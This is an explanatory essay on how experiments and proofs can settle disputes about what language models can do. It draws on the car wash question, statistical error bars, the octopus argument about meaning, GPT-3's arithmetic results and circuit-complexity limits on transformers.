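# Using experiments to settle disputes about what language models can do

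## What a claim about ability says, and what a test can show

Early in 2026, a question about a car wash set off an argument over whether AI chatbots can reason. A user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to that post and counts 943 comments about it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took the answers as confirmation that these systems are not intelligent, while defenders blamed people for writing an unclear question.

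Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. In arguments about what these models can do, often somebody shows an output and the two sides disagree about what it proves. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to models, asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash. On a single run each, 11 gave the correct answer, "drive", and 42 answered "walk". He then ran every model ten more times, and some of the results changed. OpenAI's GPT-5, right the first time, was right in 7 of the 10 runs. Sonar, from the search company Perplexity, had also been right but now failed all ten. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, had been wrong but now got 6 right. A ranking based only on the first run would have put Sonar above GLM-4.7.

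### Why one output is only a sample

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Before converting the scores, the software divides them by a setting called the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, while a high one spreads it out and makes the draw more random.

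*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured the probabilities from which answers are drawn. For seven models and a car wash 100 metres away, it calculated the difference between the log probabilities of "walk" and "drive". Six models gave "walk" the higher probability, with average differences from 2.2 to 13.8. A difference of 2.2 makes "walk" about nine times as probable as "drive", so at a temperature of 1 roughly one draw in ten would give the right answer, "drive". At 13.8 it would be about one in a million, but a screenshot of a single wrong answer would look the same in both cases.

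Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but it can mislead in another way. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of such tests from the AI company Anthropic, Miller (2024) points out that zero temperature rounds the result on each question. On a true-or-false question, a model that would otherwise have a 51% chance of being right will always be right, and one with a 49% chance will always be wrong.

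The prompt, meaning the whole text given to the model, matters at least as much. Jo ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times under each of several prompts, at a temperature of 0.7. Given only the question, the model never answered correctly. When the prompt told it to act as an expert adviser and write out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was correct 17 times out of 20. Adding details about the user and the trip raised this to 20. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), gave the same four-part instruction to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instruction alone, the model was correct 20 times out of 20, and 100 out of 100 on a rerun. When the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts like those companies use in products, the model was correct 0 times out of 20 with one and 6 out of 20 with the other.

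So the question of whether Sonnet can solve the car wash problem has no answer until someone specifies the prompt. We therefore use "capability" to mean what a model can do under stated conditions, not what it did in one trial.

### Four kinds of claim

People on both sides of the car wash argument ran together claims that need quite different evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
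|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: a model can do a thing at least once | GPT-5 can answer the car wash question | One genuine success | Only a proof that it cannot; failures just lower the likely rate |
| Rate: how often a model succeeds over a defined population of tasks | GPT-5 answers it correctly in 70% of runs | Many trials with a result close to 70% | Many trials with a result far from 70% |
| Impossibility: no model of a given kind can do a thing | No model trained only on text can answer it | A proof; failures lend support and no more | One genuine success by a model of that kind |
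| Mechanism: how a model succeeds or fails | Models answer "walk" because the distance outweighs the purpose of the trip | A test on which rival explanations predict different results, and this one predicts correctly | The same test, with the result that a rival predicted |

The word "genuine" matters because a correct answer can come from luck or bad reasoning. A coin flip would get the car wash question right half the time, and Sonar's one correct answer rested on an argument that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) accounts for luck by counting a question as within a model's reach only if the chance of success in a single attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance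 of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1% this reaches 63% after 100 attempts, so an existence claim should come with the number of attempts behind it. One success is enough to establish the claim when guessing could not plausibly produce the result, as with a long mathematical proof.

A single failure refutes only a claim of perfect reliability, since it is consistent with any lower success rate. The model may also not be at fault. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and mistakes in reading off the answer among the possible causes of a failure. Jo's first scoring program made mistakes in reading off the answer. It searched each reply for the words "walk" and "drive", classed every reply that discussed both as ambiguous, and reported 0% for every prompt.

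An average pass rate also doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks four times each and passes 60% of the attempts. It may solve six tasks every time and the other four never, or it may solve nine tasks at least once but none of them all four times. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates these patterns, because in the first case the model cannot do four of the tasks, and in the second it can do nine of them, but unreliably.

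Wunderlich made an impossibility claim about the 33 models that failed all ten runs, writing that the correct answer "isn't accessible to them". Yet one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave 17 correct answers out of 20 in Jo's test once the prompt changed. (Jo's car wash was 100 metres away, which may make the question slightly easier, though the bare question still scored zero.) Ten failures could not have supported the claim anyway, because a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times running about once in twenty tries. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) describes the general problem that new prompting techniques kept raising scores, so nobody could be sure that a negative result would hold up under the next one. The effort to get a model's best performance is called elicitation, and the strength of an impossibility claim based on experiments depends on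 how good the elicitation was.

Claims about mechanism need a different sort of experiment. *The Model Says Walk* varied the distance in the car wash question and, as a control, in a question about a coffee shop, where walking is a good answer. If a model treated the presence of the car as a requirement, it should prefer driving to the car wash at any distance. None of the seven models did. The preference for walking fell with distance along a similar curve in both questions, though it was lower for the car wash. The need for the car therefore affected the answer, but only as one consideration weighed against a short walk. This was true even of GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that favoured "drive" at 100 metres, so its correct answer there did not come from treating the car as a requirement.

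A correct answer can also have more than one explanation. The Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense, has a model decide what a pronoun refers to. In one example, a tree falls through a roof, and "it" must be either removed (the tree) or repaired (the roof). Texts mention repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so a model could choose correctly from word statistics alone. Ananya reports in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that Yanai Elazar and colleagues checked this in 2021 by altering the sentences until they made no sense and giving them to RoBERTa, a model that had scored above 80% on the original challenge in some tests. It still got at least 60% right, where guessing would give 50%. A model may also be recalling the answer if the test items or their answers were in its training data, a problem researchers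 call contamination. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says that the car wash question has already stopped working as a challenge for this reason.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to decide whether a failure shows a lack of knowledge. In 2020 Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged people who test machines to borrow their distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when prompted to show it. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But they stare longer, as if surprised, when researchers show them objects that float without support. They know that things fall, but drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

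Researchers can also use the distinction between competence and performance to confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, but this may be because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone counts this as better evidence of missing competence than chimpanzees' failure to speak, since the researchers had removed the obvious obstacle. Without cases like Nim's, someone defending a claim of competence could attribute any failure to performance.

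In the human comparison for Wunderlich's test, 10,000 people had to choose between "drive" and "walk", and 71.5% chose "drive". Few would conclude that the rest lack common sense or believe they can wash a car without bringing it along. They were probably in a hurry. A model's wrong answer can likewise be put down to something other than missing ability, if a test supports that explanation.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tried to supply that backing. They wrote 1,145 questions in which numbers distract from an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers picked questions that had made a strong model fail, so this figure does not estimate how often models err in everyday use. When they took away the misleading framing and probed for the relevant fact, models that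 had gone along with the plan could often supply it. Wu and colleagues call this a failure of "elicitation, not competence". Whether they are right depends on what competence means. The models had the fact, but under those prompts they lacked the habit of applying it in the middle of a calculation, which a person who relies on a model for plans needs it to do.

One old view in philosophy is that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt this view in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions (a prompt, a temperature, a way of drawing tokens) under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Requiring reliability excludes a program that picks tokens at random, which will eventually produce any given answer. Allowing for background conditions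 keeps a bad prompt from counting against the model. Requiring that the model "tries" excludes coincidence, as when a model told to output 57 whatever it is asked gives the right answer to 23 + 34 without adding.

A language model may have no intentions, so Harding and Sharadin define trying by behaviour. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the sum changes, say from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, and stays the same when only the wording changes. An evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test and measures reliability on the rest. They concede that no such test can distinguish two capabilities that would produce identical behaviour in every case, and that for some tasks, such as translation, any change of wording changes the task.

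The result can depend heavily on which answers the evaluator discards. In *The Model Says Walk*, changes to the distance moved every model towards "drive", although the distance is irrelevant, while changes to the purpose of the trip had smaller and inconsistent effects. By the behavioural test, many of the "walk" answers would probably not count as attempts to get a car washed, so the evaluator would discard them, while a sceptic would score them as failures. The sceptic has a point, because the model's mistake was not taking up the task. To guard against abuse, Harding and Sharadin have evaluators fix the test in advance, and they trust a result less when the model tries on a narrower range of questions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) offers a simpler definition that does not depend on whether the model tries, and most experiments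 can test only for capability in this sense. Under this definition, a model has a capability over a stated set of inputs if its outputs on those inputs approximately match the correct ones.

### How far a score can be off

Each question or task in a test is an item. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for, an issue that comes up later in the dispute over theory of mind. How much of a score is due to luck is a separate question.

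Miller treats the items as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the one that unlimited items would give. For n items marked right or wrong, with a share p correct, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 80 out of 100 items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from roughly 72% to 88%. Over repeated tests, intervals computed this way contain the true value 95% of the time. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it to 2 points takes four times as many items, or 400.

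The formula also works for repeated runs of one question, but the result then applies only to that question. Sonnet 4.6 was correct in 100 runs out of 100, which doesn't show how it would score on other everyday problems. For GPT-5's 7 out of 10, the standard error is over 14 points, and methods better suited to small samples give an interval of about 40% to 89%. Wunderlich remarked that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average human. The human figure comes from 10,000 people and is accurate to within a point, but GPT-5's true rate could be below 50% or well above the human average. The formula breaks down at the extremes. For 0 out of 20 it gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true rate of 14% would get that score in about one of every twenty tests.

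Comparing two scores adds their uncertainties together. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less often than a threshold fixed in advance, usually 5% of the time. In Jo's test, a prompt that stated where the car was parked scored 6 out of 20, against 17 for the four-part instruction. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about once in a thousand times, so 20 runs were more than enough to tell the two prompts apart. Jo also credits details about the user with a further 10 points (two runs) and retrieved background about the trip with the last 5 (one run), but 20 runs are too few to support those conclusions. Chance alone would match or exceed even the whole step from 17 to 20 nearly a quarter of the time.

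A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose two models would score 80% and 85% on an unlimited number of items, and each answers a different set of 100. The difference in their scores will be statistically significant only about 15% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 900 items per model. A report of "no significant difference" from the smaller test is therefore very weak evidence that the models are equal. Testers can increase power by giving both models the same items and comparing the results item by item, a method that matters in the dispute over school mathematics problems.

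## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning, and how it was tested

Wunderlich's impossibility claim about the car wash question was based on failed runs, but such a claim can also be based on theory. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. They objected to colleagues and journalists who described the models of the day, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, as understanding language.

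### The octopus on the telegraph cable

They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, and write it as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke, such as getting somebody to open a window. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. The intent always concerns something other than words, though this may be something abstract, like a bank account, or a world that exists only in the speaker's mind.

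Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. They conclude that such a system cannot learn how expressions pair with intents, because it receives only the expressions, however much text it is trained on.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies with great accuracy. One day he cuts the cable and answers A, pretending to be B. Small talk goes well, since a chatty reply only has to fit what came before. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know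 what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he repeats something B used to say to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept that, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, because a useful answer requires some invention and a link between words and things.

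Bender and Koller add two plainer cases. In the first, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does with its inputs, so it could not work out a program's output. In the second, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, so it could not count the jumping dogs in a picture. They call these tests "ridiculous" because the training data lacked what the tests require, and they argue that text alone likewise lacks what a model needs to learn meaning.

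So far the claim is about what a model has learned, but they also predict that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

### Five bears and five sums

In two appendices, Bender and Koller tried the idea on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In their prompt for the bear scenario, a man named Robinson cries for help and a survivalist begins to answer. They printed the first five completions. One advised Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another included a hashtag and turned into a news report about a captured grizzly. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks, but that none of the completions would have helped A.

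To test arithmetic, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals". Four of its continuations answered seven, six, ten and five, and another gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

Five failures on one sum are weak evidence even about GPT-2. A model that completed the sentence correctly 45% of the time would miss five times in a row in about one test out of twenty. The prompt is also a problem, because GPT-2 had learned to continue web text. Two of its five completions turned into what looks like fan fiction, one of them with Elsa and Olaf from the film *Frozen*. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, the language researcher Julian Michael describes such tests as "out-of-task". A plausible continuation need not be a true one. He remarks that even an atom-for-atom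 copy of a human would fail such a test if its job were to predict web text.

The remark about "any pure LM" therefore had only the theory to support it. Bender and Koller held that arithmetic requires interpreting language in terms of an external world, in this case the world of numbers. If text gives a model no access to any such world, no model trained on text alone can add.

### What GPT-3 could add

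The counterexample was public before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference that July. In May 2020 researchers at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a text predictor with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They tested it on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random instances of each, and accepted only exact answers. Each problem was a question such as "What is 48 plus 76?" In one condition the prompt contained no worked examples, and in another it did. The percentages of correct answers appear side by side in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022):

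| Length of numbers | Addition, no examples | Addition, with examples | Subtraction, no examples | Subtraction, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 digits | 76.9 | 100.0 | 58.0 | 98.9 |
| Up to 3 digits | 34.2 | 80.4 | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| Up to 4 digits | 4.0 | 25.5 | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| Up to 5 digits | 0.65 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 9.9 |

With 2,000 problems, the standard error of the 80.4% figure is less than one point. The next largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems only about half the time, even with examples. GPT-2 was much smaller still, so its failures were weak evidence about what every possible model could do.

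A model can get a sum right by memorizing it. "Three plus five" must occur many times on the web, and there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100. There are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000, so the three-digit results are better evidence. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. They found 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search would have missed problems written in other layouts, but memory could explain a score of 80% only if the search had missed a very large number of them. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, which is an error in calculation rather than recall.

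GPT-3 got more than three quarters of two-digit additions right even without worked examples. A defender could object to results that relied on such examples, because Bender and Koller had allowed that a cue declaring the task, such as "tl;dr" to get a summary, might count as more than pure form, and solved sums look like a stronger cue of the same sort.

Results from newer models are less ambiguous. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four models trained only to predict text, with no later training in following instructions or in arithmetic. They scored 98.5% to 100% on simple additions and 99.5% to 100% on subtractions. LLaMA 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, got one of the perfect scores. The researchers also found that the models process different digit positions along separate internal pathways, which suggests they calculate digit by digit rather than look up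 whole sums.

### Whether the claim about meaning falls too

Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic was wrong. It followed from two premises: that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone, and that a system cannot do sums without understanding what number words mean. At least one of these must be false. Someone could keep the first and reject the second, holding that a system can add without understanding numbers. That position is consistent, but anyone who takes it can no longer cite GPT-2's bad arithmetic as evidence that it had not learned meaning.

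Bender and Koller had a similar answer ready for translation. By 2018 researchers had built systems that learned to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems ever matched ordinary translation systems, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that, by their argument, such a result would mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If they can say the same about every task, no system's success can count against their argument.

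Michael thinks critics who run the octopus scenarios on real models have misread them. The scenarios are "illustrative, not diagnostic": they draw attention to what B knows and the octopus doesn't. The prediction that accompanies them is very weak, since it says only that some test exists which a text-trained system would fail, and passing any number of tests cannot refute that. The blogger Gwern Branwen had given several of the prompts to GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about the bear. Michael was unimpressed by the bear. GPT-3's training data almost certainly contained advice on handling wildlife, whereas the story was about coping with something new. He also counted the coaxing against GPT-3, because A needed help and had no time to refine her prompt. (For a bare existence claim, coaxing is legitimate elicitation.)

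He is equally critical of the other side, writing that anyone unimpressed by GPT-3's successes should be just as sceptical of the GPT-2 completions. He recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the pronoun test described earlier, at which someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. She replied that the challenge would then not be "the test we thought it was". Later events supported her, but people who give that reply every time a system passes a test are no longer learning from the results.

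### Meaning from relations between concepts

Another reply disputes the first premise. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. People understand "justice" although it has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" although none exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online. It is a stamp, roughly, because a person pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. The concept gets its meaning from its relations to payment, letters and delivery, which philosophers call its conceptual role. Text holds evidence about such relations because people who had the concepts wrote it, just as the moon's movements hold evidence about gravity.

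Piantadosi and Hill therefore argue that nobody can tell what a model means by a word from its training data alone, without examining how its internal states relate to each other. Colour is a good test because a text model has never seen any. They cite a 2021 experiment in which a model trained on text had recovered key parts of the geometry of colour space. In a second experiment that year, models needed only a few examples linking words to real colours to align their own structure with that of colour space.

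Michael had imagined almost the same thing happening to the octopus. In his version, the octopus knows where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what "light" or "warm" means. When the octopus comes ashore and A shows him the two ends of each scale, he can immediately use "lavender" correctly. Michael says the octopus learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

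This narrows the disagreement a good deal. Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks some of it, such as what a coconut looks like. They still disagree about how much text can teach a model and whether to call what it learns "meaning". Experiments can address the first question but can't settle the second, which depends on how "meaning" is defined.

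The appeal to conceptual roles also has weaknesses. Its examples work best against the view that every meaningful word must refer to an object, but Bender and Koller's definition is broader and allows for abstract and imaginary worlds. Millière and Buckner (2026) add in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that if a concept's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, revising one concept could change the meaning of every word. The philosopher Ned Block's original version also required conceptual roles to connect the senses with action, and a language model has neither senses nor actions in any straightforward way.

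Other philosophers agree that meaning involves reference but deny that a speaker needs contact with the thing referred to. On the theories of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a name refers through a chain of use that goes back to when someone first gave it, so people can talk about historical figures they know almost nothing about. Models get their words from people, so their words might refer too. Critics reply that passing on a name requires intending to use it as others did, and it is unclear whether models have intentions. Even if the critics are wrong, the argument shows only that a model's sentences are about something. Bender and Koller would still ask whether the model can recover what a speaker intends.

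### Which models count as trained on form alone

The best defence of the original position relies on Bender and Koller's own definition of a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. They explicitly excluded systems with further training on, for example, reading comprehension questions, where the data specify how one text relates to another. After learning to predict text, today's chatbots also train on sample conversations and on people's rankings of their answers. Millière and Buckner describe an argument that training on such rankings can connect a model's internal states to the world, because it favours states that help to produce factually accurate answers. If so, a chatbot that gives A excellent advice about the bear is not a counterexample, because its training included more than form.

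This means that almost nothing chatbots do counts as evidence against the thesis, but also that the thesis implies little about them. It doesn't defend the remark about arithmetic, because neither GPT-3 as tested in 2020 nor the four models of 2025 had such extra training.

Web text may also never have been pure form. Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller granted that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but they called this "partial grounding" and said that developers would first have to equip the system to identify and interpret the tests. Michael disagrees, arguing that the expected result in a unit test often comes directly after the input, so a model that predicts the next token well at that point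 is in effect running the program.

Sums on the web work the same way. After "48 plus 76 is", the best prediction is the answer, and nobody had to equip GPT-3 to recognise such passages. If these sums count as partial grounding, GPT-2 had that grounding too, so neither GPT-2's failures nor GPT-3's successes are evidence about a system trained on form alone. Otherwise, form alone was enough to learn addition.

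### What the argument had to fix in advance

The proponents of a theoretical argument like this have to say which systems it covers before an experiment can bear on it. Their definition must be precise enough to settle whether the argument still applies to a model given unit tests, worked examples or human rankings. They also have to name a task and a score on it that the argument rules out. The phrase "a sufficiently sensitive test" specifies neither. Finally, they have to commit to the premise that links the task to meaning, so that they cannot discard it once a model succeeds. The remark about "Three plus five equals" came closest to meeting these requirements, which is why evidence could overturn it while the rest of the paper stayed in dispute.

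Researchers could turn the Java example into an experiment by stripping every unit test, comment and recorded output from a large body of code, training a model on what was left, and asking it for the outputs of new programs. If the model did much better than guessing, that would refute the claim for Java. If it failed, that would support the claim only for models of that size trained on that amount of code. For ordinary language, the colour experiments suggest measuring how many labelled colours a model needs before it can name the rest, and comparing that with the number needed by a similar model not trained on text. If models can learn nothing from text about what colour words mean, training on text should not lower that number.

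Millière and Buckner acknowledge that theory can settle some questions before anyone trains a model. But they warn against the "redescription fallacy" of concluding that a model can only predict tokens because it was trained to predict them. Their example of a sounder approach is complexity theory, where researchers can prove that a precisely defined kind of network cannot perform a particular computation.

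## Mathematical proofs about what transformers cannot compute

Complexity theorists study how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires as its inputs get longer. Their results about language models concern the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of them. A transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, whether the prompt is ten words long or a thousand. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, using a mechanism called attention that moves information between tokens. One pass through the stack produces one new token.

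Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what a transformer can do in a single pass. They assumed that the number of bits it uses to store each number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. That is about enough bits to give each token its own number. For GPT-3, which read up to 2,048 tokens, 11 bits would be enough. Under this assumption, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass.

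### Shallow circuits and shuffled cups

A circuit is a network of simple gates joined by wires that run only forwards. Each gate in a TC⁰ circuit outputs 1 if at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with the number of gates growing no faster than some power of that length. Merrill and Sabharwal also require that a simple program can generate all the circuits, which prevents anyone from building precomputed answers into them.

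In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) outline how these proofs work. The prover builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and joins these circuits together. The combined circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed. It includes counting gates because attention averages over many tokens.

One task that probably lies outside TC⁰ is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a list of moves, each of which rearranges the cups in one of 120 ways. A person would work through the list in order. A parallel machine can combine the moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 moves. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while a TC⁰ circuit has a fixed depth. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*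 (2024), researchers widely conjecture that no such circuit can do the task. If they are right, no transformer can do it in one pass for lists of every length, whatever its size or training.

Nobody has proved that conjecture. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The theorem that transformers are within TC⁰ holds without the conjecture, but the list of tasks they can't do, which includes solving systems of linear equations, depends on it.

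Merrill and Sabharwal add that their limits apply to exact solutions and "large enough" inputs. In the cup example, if a model needed one layer for each round of pairing, ten layers would be enough for about 1,000 moves, and GPT-3's 96 layers for more moves than anyone could write down. So a model that answers at once and gets every 50-move list right would not contradict the theorem or the conjecture. If it gets them wrong, its training is a more likely cause than these limits.

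The same is true of a limit that doesn't depend on a conjecture. If a transformer uses a fixed number of bits for each number, however long the input, it falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no counting gates. Such circuits provably cannot decide whether most of the digits in a string of 0s and 1s are 1s. Real models do use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, but that doesn't mean they will fail on a string of 100 digits. Higher precision would not remove the original limit, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond what is practical.

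### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their 2022 proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Chatbots do this whenever they write more than one token. In step-by-step reasoning, a model can write down the arrangement of the cups after each move, so on the next pass it needs only the latest arrangement and the next move. The text serves as its memory, and the number of passes can grow with the list of moves even though the number of layers is fixed.

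*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much this adds depends on the number of steps. With about log n steps for an input of n tokens, or ten steps for 1,000 tokens, the model gains almost nothing, and according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey it remains in TC⁰. With n steps it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The cup task needs 120 states, one for each arrangement. With n² steps the model can determine whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. If the number of steps can grow as any power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

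These positive results prove only that some setting of a transformer's parameters can do the task, and training may never find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal also used an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered design. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result that transformers with the kind of attention real models use can simulate any computer program, given unlimited steps. Training may still miss the suitable parameters, so only a test will show whether a trained model can do a particular task.

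The 2022 theorem is therefore correct, but it describes a different system from the one most people use. It applies to a chatbot that must reply with a single token, and it limits how much any model can work out between one written token and the next. Merrill and Sabharwal cite experiments from 2023 in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed on reasoning problems modelled on these theorems, so the theory was a useful guide to where models would struggle. The theorem doesn't show that a model can't track 50 moves while writing each one down, because its main condition is that the model answers in a single token.

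### The argument that errors compound

Writing more steps also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues asked models to multiply numbers of increasing length. GPT-4 was right 59% of the time when multiplying two three-digit numbers and 4% of the time with two four-digit numbers, though prompt wording affects such scores a good deal.

Dziri and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, failure becomes nearly certain as the numbers grow. Their proof is based on long multiplication. To multiply by an n-digit number, the model multiplies by each of the n digits, shifts the results and adds them up. The proof assumes that the model gets each of these smaller multiplications wrong with some fixed probability and always adds perfectly. Two mistakes might cancel out, but the upper bound on the chance of that shrinks tenfold with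 each extra digit. As n increases, the probability of a wrong product approaches 1.

People often apply the same reasoning to any long piece of work. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all of them right with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. That calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. If the model catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the error rate per step drops to 0.1% and the chance of success rises to about 90%. Errors can also cluster, because a model that misunderstands a problem may get everything in it wrong. In the extreme case, all the errors fall in 1% of tasks and the model gets the other 99% right.

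The error rate can also change from one model to the next. At one mistake in a hundred steps, the chance of a flawless result falls to half after 69 steps, while at one in a million that drop takes nearly 700,000 steps. The theorem is true in both cases because it concerns only the limit as the length goes to infinity.

Newer models have shown that the argument settles little about any particular length. In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at "multiplying large numbers". He quotes the remark in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, and admits that he failed to imagine models finding mathematical proofs within five years. Long proofs are a severe test of the claim that errors must pile up, since one bad step can ruin a proof. In October 2026 a Claude model found the algorithm in Anthropic's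 *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refuted a well-known conjecture. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. When a checker like this finds a faulty step, a model or a person can repair it, and the compounding argument doesn't account for such repairs. A chatbot that can run code can also multiply large numbers without working through the digits itself.

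The argument still applies where nothing reveals a mistake, for instance when a model copies figures between documents and nobody checks them. To use it in such cases, a critic needs measurements of the model's error rate per step and of how often it detects its own errors.

### Whether machines can learn human behaviour from data

Iris van Rooij and colleagues make a much broader impossibility claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argue that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in polynomial time. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour. She must use them to produce a program that behaves as a human might, but it only has to do so somewhat more often than chance.

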